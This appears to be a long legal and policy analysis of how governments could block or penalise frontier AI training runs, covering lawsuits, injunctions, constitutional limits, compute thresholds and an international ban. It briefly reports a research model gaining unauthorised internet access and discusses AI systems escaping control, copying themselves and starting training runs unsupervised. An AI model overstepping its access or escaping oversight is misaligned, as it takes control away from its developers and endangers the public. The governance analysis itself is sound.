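- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

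Only the first two are about development. The case against training is harder to make because a practice is usually "unlawful" under this statute only if it breaks some other law. Hacking breaks other laws, but no statute forbids training a large model. The plaintiffs therefore also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's use of property.

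The plaintiffs use the companies' own words as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also describes the July attack on Hugging Face, which supports the plaintiffs' case because the harm came from a company's development work before any release.

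Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted resources as such a loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, as long as the organisation had not spent them on the lawsuit itself.

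EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the nonprofits want. The first would bar each defendant company from developing or deploying a system more capable than the best one it had on the day the nonprofits sued. The second would bar the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

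The first order would be hard to obey precisely. A new model may be better than the old one at programming and worse at medicine, and its developer can't be sure how capable it will be until after training. A company might also break the order just by fine-tuning an existing model. A limit in FLOP would be easier to follow and to check, though FLOP is only a rough measure of capability.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled. The companies can continue training until the trial, and perhaps through the appeals, unless the plaintiffs win a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is under way.

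### What plaintiffs have to prove before trial

When California judges consider a preliminary injunction, they weigh how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial and whether the plaintiffs would suffer more without the order than the defendants would suffer with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Federal courts use a stricter test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

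The federal judge Richard Posner expressed the basic idea as a formula in 1986. A court should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff wins at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. In the earlier example, the run had an expected harm of $1 billion. If waiting for the trial would cost its developer $500 million, the plaintiffs would need more than a one-in-three chance of winning at trial to get the order.

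Courts don't let plaintiffs with almost no legal case stop a run by describing a big enough catastrophe, although the formula, taken literally, would. In California, a judge can't grant a preliminary injunction, however great the harm, unless the plaintiff has some possibility of winning. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough for an injunction.

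The nonprofits have good evidence that money could not repair the worst harms. According to their complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They will have a harder time proving that such an incident is likely to happen before trial, or that stopping five companies would prevent it.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. One objection is that the plaintiffs treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as a lack of real control over them. Society allows aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly, because people can test them and limit the risks. This is a blogger's analysis, but the developers will probably make the same argument.

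They also have a procedural defence. California courts can decline to grant an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to decide complex economic policy that is better left to a legislature or an agency. A freeze on five companies' most advanced models would very clearly require this.

Cost could also be an obstacle, because private plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction in California normally have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. On the earlier figures, a month of idle time on 100,000 chips could cost more than $100 million. The judge has some discretion over the amount, but four nonprofits could not guarantee anything close to that sum.

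One advantage of the injunctions that SB 27 would allow is that a state attorney general enforcing a clear limit on training would have a much easier case than the nonprofits do. California does not require attorneys general to post a bond. If a statute specifically allows them to seek an injunction and they will probably win, courts there also presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

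### How long the states have waited

Florida's case shows how slow this process can be. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The case then went to federal court, and a federal judge did not return it to state court until September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint, writing in the motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for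 one company.

The motion was still pending on 13 November, after 46 days. That is about half of a 90-day training run, and twice as long as 100,000 H100s take to reach 10^26 FLOP. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But the order usually lasts only a few weeks, and the plaintiff has to convince the judge that even a short wait would be too dangerous.

The eight states sued OpenAI in October. They want penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge might hesitate to use those words, because an injunction has to tell a company clearly what it may not do. There is no agreed test for this kind of alignment, so OpenAI could not know in advance whether a particular run was allowed.

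### How quickly a company can halt its own work

Companies can stop a run much faster than courts can order them to. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause began eight days before Florida's motion, so the motion did not cause it. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had announced the pause by then.

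OpenAI says it now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would perform about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.002% of 10^26 FLOP, so the technical delay hardly matters once someone inside the company decides to halt a job.

The figure comes from OpenAI and measures how fast a model stops producing output. Stopping the output would also stop reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. In pre-training, the model learns from existing data, so the company might need a different control to stop the run.

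The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. According to the nonprofits' complaint, OpenAI discovered the July attack days after it happened. A regulator could require every large developer to have a halt system and test it regularly, but somebody would still have to notice the problem and have the authority to act. OpenAI itself chose when to start and end its September pause.

### Emergency and national-security powers

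No US statute explicitly lets the president or an agency halt a domestic training run. Several older laws might allow it, but there is an obstacle to using each of them.

| Power | What it allows | Main obstacle to halting a domestic run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | The president can give defence orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities | Congress designed it to secure supplies for national defence, and most of it lapses unless Congress renews it |
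| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad, and an American company's own run may involve no such transaction |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Department of Commerce can require licences to send chips, software or technology abroad | Training inside the United States is not an export |
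| Section 706 of the Communications Act | The president can close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war | A data centre may not count as such a facility |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC needs a judge's order and has to show that the practice probably breaks the law |

The Defense Production Act looks the most promising, because the president could direct computing power to defence work and leave less for the run. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A government that wanted the chips left idle would struggle to show that it needed them for defence. When President Biden used the act to collect reports on large runs, critics said even that stretched it too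 far.

Export controls could slow a run indirectly. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so if the Department of Commerce controlled the methods used to train frontier models, companies might need licences for many of their own researchers. A team of American citizens could still continue the run.

American lawyers broadly agree that the president needs legal authority to order a training run stopped and can't just declare an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

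There is less agreement about how far the existing statutes reach. A government lawyer could point to their broad wording and to judges' frequent deference to the president on national security. A developer could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and halting frontier AI would surely be such a decision. No court has ruled on the use of any of these powers against a training run, so a president who tried could expect an immediate lawsuit. The run might still stop if the company obeyed the order before suing.

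Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by passing a statute that says who can halt a run, on what evidence and for how long. That statute, like any law requiring a licence, would still have to comply with the Constitution.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. If training is speech, requiring a licence to train a model could face the same objections as requiring one to publish a newspaper. If it isn't, the government needs little more than a reasonable purpose to require a licence.

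In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues for protection on the grounds that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. Barthold also argues that a company, like a newspaper editor, makes editorial choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave. Barthold is mainly concerned with rules on what chatbots may say, but the point about training data would apply to training too.

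Courts have not settled even whether an AI model's outputs are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a case against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed despite a First Amendment defense, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech. Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong. The parties later settled.

A government would counter that a compute threshold regulates an industrial process, because it limits how many operations the chips perform and leaves the developer free to choose any data and to train the model to express any opinion. Courts usually uphold a rule that affects speech only incidentally if it serves an important purpose unrelated to the message and does not burden much more speech than it needs to. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the state was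 acting against something that was not speech.

A developer might cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) in response. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 a year, so only a few large publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, partly because it singled out the press and partly because it fell on so few publishers. A compute threshold also limits an input and applies to a few large companies. But ink and paper pose no danger, whereas a compute threshold is meant to prevent hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

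The government has the better argument when defending a plain limit on compute. Its argument would be weaker if officials decided which runs to allow based on the opinions a model might express. It would probably also be weaker for a rule against publishing weights, because several courts have treated publishing computer code as speech.

### The rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule or order that blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, whether they are injunctions against speech or licensing requirements. The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), closely resembles the San Francisco lawsuit. Minnesota had used a public nuisance law to shut down a newspaper that attacked local officials, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional.

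Courts can set the presumption aside for national security, but rarely do. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

The closest example of a licence for computer code comes from the 1990s, when the US government required permission to export encryption software and counted posting its source code online as export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged the rule. In 1999, a federal appeals court in California held that it was a prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no way to get a prompt court decision. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and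 the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The opinion therefore isn't binding, but it shows how a judge might view a licence to train.

Whether the law could require a licence would depend heavily on how the licence worked. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that licensed films had to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the board had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. For permits that don't depend on content, such as a permit for a large event in a park, the Court later required only clear standards and a real chance of judicial review.

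A training licence based on the size of the run, the developer's identity and its security plan looks more like the park permit, while one that depended on whether officials considered a model's values acceptable would look more like film censorship. If courts treated training as speech, requiring explicit approval for the very largest runs would also conflict with the film rules, because a regulator could block a run by not answering. It would be easier to defend a rule that gave the regulator a short deadline, after which it had to ask a judge to extend the block.

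### Search limits on monitoring

The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable government searches. It would affect how a regulator could find out about training runs, whether it wanted to stop them or punish them afterwards.

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguishes mainly between measurements and content. A law could probably require a cloud company to report how much computing power a customer used and for how long. People generally have weaker privacy rights in records that another business keeps about them. Cloud companies already keep these records for billing, which also makes it harder for a customer to argue that the company was acting as an agent of the government.

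Lu thinks it would be much riskier to require cloud companies to look at a customer's data or code. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and hold the keys themselves. They also offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the cloud company even while the chips process it. Lu argues that customers who take these steps have a reasonable expectation of privacy, so forcing the company to give access could be an unconstitutional search. Requiring the company to write software that breaks the encryption could also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech in the form of code. The First Amendment argument is more speculative, since courts don't treat everything that code does as speech.

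In Lu's view, a rule the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have crossed this line. It would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. Reporting a customer's name, address and payment method would have raised few problems. But a company might have needed to examine the data or the model to judge what the model could do, and the proposal did not explain how to make that judgment.

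The constitutional limit therefore fits compute thresholds fairly well, because a regulator can enforce them mainly by measuring chip-hours. It would make SB 27's limits on research harder to enforce, since telling research from customer service may require a closer look at each computing job.

Inspections of data centres raise a similar problem. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not demand to see a hotel's guest records without first giving the owner a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but AI data centres are not currently among them. A law requiring unannounced inspections would need to provide for warrants, or the government would need to persuade courts that large-scale AI training qualifies for the exception. A developer could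 also agree to inspections as a condition of its licence, though courts might not accept every condition.

### Due process

The Constitution also forbids the government to take someone's property or liberty without due process, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. A developer's procedural rights depend on what it stands to lose. A first-time applicant may have no right to a licence if the law leaves the decision to officials, but a company that already has a licence and is halfway through a run has a much stronger claim to a hearing before officials cancel its licence. A licensing law should therefore specify when a developer gains the right to train a model and the right to keep and use the resulting weights.

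Emergencies are an exception to the usual right to a hearing first. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it considered rotten before giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A regulator could use the same reasoning to suspend a run for a few days. Deleting the weights before a hearing would be harder to justify, because officials could store them securely until then. Damages would also be less likely to compensate the owner fully than in the food case, because a deleted frontier model would be hard to price.

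Rules also have to be clear enough to follow. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be clear enough if the law explained how to count them, but a ban on "unsafe" training might not be. This requirement applies to fines as much as to licences, and courts are especially strict about clarity when people could go to prison.

### Why penalties usually face a lower bar

Courts object more to prior restraints than to later punishment because a licensing requirement or an injunction keeps the speaker silent while the case is undecided, even if it later turns out to be unlawful. With a fine, the speaker can go ahead, and the government has to prove that a violation has happened. Officials who issue licences also have a reason to be too cautious, since they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for allowing a harmless run.

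Statutes and injunctions also differ in how a person can challenge them. Someone accused of breaking a statute can argue in their defence that it is unconstitutional. In federal court and many states, someone who disobeys an injunction usually can't use this defence, so a person who thinks an injunction is unconstitutional usually has to obey it while appealing. California lets people challenge an injunction as unconstitutional even after disobeying it.

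In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the government confiscated and destroyed the stock of a chain of adult bookshops after convicting its owner of racketeering and selling obscene material. The Supreme Court held that this was a punishment for past crimes and not a prior restraint, even though much of the stock was lawful. If training counts as speech at all, this reasoning suggests that a court could more easily order a developer to give up its weights after convicting it of an illegal run than forbid the run in advance.

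But the First Amendment applies to penalties too. Barthold points to *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The law punished booksellers even if they did not know what their books contained, so they would have stocked fewer lawful books to be safe. In a damages case against OpenAI, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

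If courts decide that training is not speech, penalties lose most of this advantage. The government could then require a licence for a large run, much as it does for a nuclear plant, as long as Congress or a state legislature had clearly authorised it and developers got a fair hearing.

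## Which cases can only one of the two approaches handle?

A government can usually either block a large domestic training run in advance or punish the developer afterwards, but in some cases only one of these works. Penalties don't deter a developer with nothing to lose, and they come too late for a model that should never have been built. Blocking can't ensure that a developer's safety report is truthful, and regulators can't block runs that are too small for them to notice. A state that makes its own chips can resist both blocking and penalties.

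### Developers that cannot pay or that courts cannot reach

A fine does little to deter a developer that couldn't pay it, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Even a developer that can afford a frontier run may be unable to pay a fine afterwards. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost $84 million to $168 million at the rental prices used earlier. A startup could raise that much from investors, spend it all on the run and own nothing afterwards except the weights.

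Prison can punish offenders who have no money to pay a fine. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if an international agreement made frontier AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If the guess is roughly right, the threat of prison may deter even a developer with no money, provided its staff live where the police can arrest them.

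The case for blocking is stronger when the developer is abroad. A state can fine a foreign company that has customers, offices or bank accounts in the country, as Italy's data protection authority did with OpenAI. A company with none of these can ignore the fine, and its government may refuse to hand over its executives. The state can still order a chip seller or cloud company within its borders to refuse to supply the developer.

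### Foreign companies that need imported chips

Chinese developers are the main example. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, reports that China cannot make frontier chips at the scale it needs and depends on foreign cloud companies.

The United States can limit the computing power of companies its courts can't reach by refusing to sell them chips, but not by fining them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that importing a million H200 chips would increase the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese-made chips alone. Without those imports, China could therefore install only about 29% as much that year.

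Penalties can still somewhat deter a foreign company that wants customers outside its home country. The EU AI Act bases its fines on worldwide turnover, so a Chinese company with a small European business could owe a large amount. But the company can avoid those fines by staying out of the European market.

Blocking has limits here too. Smugglers supply some of the chips that a sales ban withholds, and the ban doesn't affect chips the company already has. The ban also gives the importing country a reason to build its own chip industry. Jordamøn (2026) argues in *Two Can Play at That Game* that American controls have had this effect, citing the mass production of Huawei's chips and the launch of frontier models on Chinese hardware. Blocking remains the better tool for now because Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, but it may lose that advantage in ten years.

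### Models whose existence is the harm

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the strongest case for blocking in *The Closing Window* (2026). The paper is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include those that could cause a catastrophe, those that could substantially help to build a model that would, and those that someone could modify to do either.

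Barnett's argument depends on the difference between training a model and using it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. If a model runs on eight chips, the 100,000 chips that trained it could run 12,500 separate copies. A government therefore has to watch a small number of very large sites before training, but every small cluster that might hold a copy afterwards.

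Deleting the model would solve this if anyone could prove that no copies were left. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even an honest developer makes many copies during training, because it spreads the weights over many chips and regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem.

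This argument is mainly about convincing a rival government, which would want very strong proof. A court dealing with an ordinary company can accept weaker proof. It can order the company to delete the weights, question the staff under oath and punish anyone who later turns out to have kept a copy. That would probably be good enough for most models, but not for one that could help someone kill millions of people, because even a single forgotten copy could be used to do so.

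If the weights had already leaked, the remaining options would be much worse. Barnett cites a RAND report on stopping a dangerous AI system that can copy itself between computers. The report considers shutting down the global internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be sure to work.

The threat of a penalty might still persuade a developer not to train such a model. But if the threat fails, the penalty can no longer protect anyone. This is the clearest case for blocking, at least for models that could cause mass deaths. The case is less clear for the rest of Barnett's category, because many models can help with AI research to some degree, and blocking them all would stop a great deal of ordinary work.

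### What if nobody knows which models are dangerous?

Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after its release, and Barnett agrees that nobody can tell beforehand. To block dangerous models before they are trained, a regulator therefore has to block every run above a certain size, including many that would have been harmless.

Whether blocking all training runs above a threshold prevents more harm than it costs developers depends on how rare the dangerous models are. Suppose one in 100 such runs would produce a model that causes $100 billion of harm, and each of the others is worth $500 million to its developer. Blocking all 100 would cost the developers of the harmless ones $49.5 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm. If only one run in 1,000 were dangerous, blocking all 1,000 would cost about $500 billion to prevent the same harm.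 Disagreements about blocking are often mostly about this frequency, and there is no good data on it.

The uncertainty weakens penalties too, because an overconfident developer won't worry about harm it doesn't expect. A fine for the size of the run avoids this problem, but it discourages the same harmless runs that a block would stop.

A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by letting models improve in small steps. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends "Plan A", a proposed deal between the US and China that would replace the race between companies with a gradually rising limit on what models can do. Developers and officials could study each generation before anyone trained the next. Inspectors could also test checkpoints during a run and stop it if the results were worrying. Either method could fail, since abilities can appear suddenly and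 a checkpoint may itself be dangerous, but both would block fewer harmless runs than a permanent ban.

### Rules about what a developer does

Many rules on AI development concern how a company behaves, such as whether it reports truthfully, tests its models properly or limits how its own staff use them. A regulator can withhold chips from a company it distrusts, but a company that already has chips and a permit can still hide a bad test result. Barnett accepts that monitoring chips is less useful where the law relies mainly on liability or on companies' own reports.

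A regulator can turn some of these rules into conditions for going ahead. Belfield suggests that developers, like nuclear plant operators, might have to submit a "safety case" (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe) before a frontier training run. Regulators could later block a release until independent testers were satisfied. Such conditions work for tests with a natural deadline, but they work badly for internal use, because staff can start using a model as soon as the weights exist, and for reports, because the regulator needs some way to discourage lies.

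Inspectors inside the company could do more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors work alongside the staff and can read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. They could investigate the jobs that use the most compute, check how long AI agents work without supervision, and make sure no AI system starts a training run by itself. Many companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes.

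Inspectors could catch a violation while it was happening, which is a good answer to the claim that only penalties can enforce rules on conduct. However, the proposal gives them read-only access, so they could see a forbidden job but not stop it. Someone else would have to order the company to stop and punish it if it refused. Companies would also have to expect a penalty for lying to their inspectors.

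Rules against certain kinds of research are even harder to enforce by blocking. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. At 50% utilisation, eight H100s perform that many operations in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

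Scher therefore lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on research. They include interviews, search warrants, sting operations and full-time auditors, and most are meant to find people rather than chips. Whistleblowers could be especially useful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects from the companies they report, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under a similar scheme, an employee whose report led to a $100 million fine would receive $10 million to $30 million, so large fines would make violations easier to detect as well as more expensive.

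Prison and fines deter people, however, and AI systems may soon do most AI research. Scher notes that these systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. The law could still punish whoever ran them, if investigators could find that person.

### Chips that the developer already owns

If a company owns its chips and they have no built-in controls, nobody can switch them off from outside, but officials with access to the building have more options. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares ways to modify existing data centres. The author thinks that a government with a year to prepare could securely disconnect the fast cables between racks of chips, or limit the connections to 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending a terabyte of weights over one connection would take about two and a half years. Training across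 many racks would become impractical, but the company could still run models for customers, because that needs much less communication between chips.

The same author is more doubtful about regularly wiping the chips' memory to destroy hidden checkpoints. A reliable wipe might have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory in a rack, and inspectors may not know about all of that memory. The crudest method is to turn off the power and have inspectors confirm that it stays off, but this would also stop all lawful work in the building.

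In the short term, penalties are the only tool for chips that developers already own. Preparing to modify the large sites takes a year, in which a developer could complete four 90-day training runs. A government that wanted a limit to last several years could modify those sites and then rely much less on the threat of penalties. It would need legal authority to make the modifications, and in the United States it might have to compensate the owners.

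### Runs below the threshold

A compute threshold does not cover smaller runs. If one of them produces a harmful model, the state has to rely on damages or on penalties for what the developer did with it. As algorithms improve, more such models can be trained below the threshold each year.

If the necessary compute falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C₀ today will take

C = C₀ / r^t

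after t years. Barnett cites estimates of r that range from 3 to 60. Suppose that models become dangerous at exactly 10^26 FLOP today and that a legislature sets its threshold there. At 50% utilisation, a run of that size needs about 26,000 H100s for 90 days. The table shows what an equally dangerous model would take in later years, with the number of H100s for a 90-day run in brackets.

| Years from now | 3 times less each year | 10 times less each year | 60 times less each year |
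| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP (26,000) | 10^26 FLOP (26,000) | 10^26 FLOP (26,000) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 (8,700) | 10^25 (2,600) | 1.7 × 10^24 (430) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 (2,900) | 10^24 (260) | 2.8 × 10^22 (7) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 (960) | 10^23 (26) | 4.6 × 10^20 (less than 1) |

After a year at the slowest of these rates, a developer could train a dangerous model with a third of the permitted compute. After two years at the fastest, it could do so on a single server.

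The fastest rate probably can't last that long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at 2 to 6 times a year, and the nine-month doubling used earlier in these examples is about 2.5 times a year. Some direct comparisons give far higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. However, there were few models to compare, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

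*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with the table. An earlier estimate held that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. The paper suggests that gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. For very small models, efficiency may have risen only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Most of the gain for larger models came from a single change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A threshold might therefore work well for several years and then suddenly stop working.

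Three years of sixtyfold annual progress would produce a 216,000-fold gain, almost ten times the earlier estimate for a decade. That could happen if AI systems greatly speed up research, but the left-hand column is a safer basis for planning. Even on that column's figures, the threshold is badly out of date within two years.

Fine-tuning adds to the problem posed by better algorithms for large runs. Ansari reports that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so a developer could substantially change a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using less than 10^24 FLOP. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that pre-training compute has become a worse guide to ability, because reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering now matter more. Researchers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which could make a large run harder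 to recognise from the size of any single cluster.

A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting officials do this quickly, as the EU AI Act does by letting the European Commission change the figure without full parliamentary approval. Tests of finished models would help officials set the threshold but wouldn't replace it, because no set of tests can cover every risk.

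But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025) think it is easy to find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In the example above, the number of chips needed for a dangerous 90-day run falls below 100 after about five years at the slowest rate, two and a half years at the middle rate, and 16 months at the fastest.

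Penalties have the same weakness, because the state can't punish a run that it never finds. If a small forbidden run is worth $1 million to its developer and the state catches one in 100, the fine has to exceed $100 million to deter it, which a small developer couldn't pay. Penalties are often the only tool for small runs, but they may not work well. If training a dangerous model ever takes only a few chips, neither approach will reliably prevent it.

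### A state that makes its own chips

Governments can't fine each other the way they fine companies, and a state with its own chip industry doesn't need to buy chips from others. China is partway to having such an industry. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that China is pursuing a "full-stack" approach, from chips to applications, and that its policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching human-level AI.

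Chip controls can still slow China down, but they can no longer prevent a single large training run. Chinese companies have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, according to the ChinaTalk estimate described earlier. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 1% of that.

A limit that applied only to American companies wouldn't solve the problem either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lasting limit would therefore need an agreement between the two governments, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

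Reaching an agreement may take pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to encourage a mutual deal. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused inspections, the other could restrict exports, disrupt chip suppliers or sabotage training runs with cyberattacks. These measures would work partly as blocks and partly as penalties. They are much riskier than a fine, because the other country can retaliate.

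Verification is a more practical subject than it was a few years ago. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discusses checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes the three approaches as complementary, with methods that vary in maturity and need more testing. Under Plan A, the chips in registered data centres would eventually let either government halt their work. AI Frontiers proposes starting with human inspectors, like those the US and the Soviet Union used to count each other's nuclear warheads.

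Inspectors from a rival country would learn many trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true, but a government can still try to stop spies, and it would give up that attempt by letting inspectors in.

### A proposal for an international ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted such an agreement in full. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would run the inspections.

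| Type of run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand and written approval from inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

These limits are very low by current standards. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The low limits leave a safety margin in case algorithms improve. To slow that improvement, the agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The technical body could allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

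The agreement would rely mainly on blocking within each country. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Before a run in the middle range, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities. Members would normally not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

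Each government would also have to punish its own citizens for forbidden research, with penalties strong enough to deter them. The draft leaves the details to each country. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

If one government suspected another of cheating, it would first ask for an explanation. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. The coalition's Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

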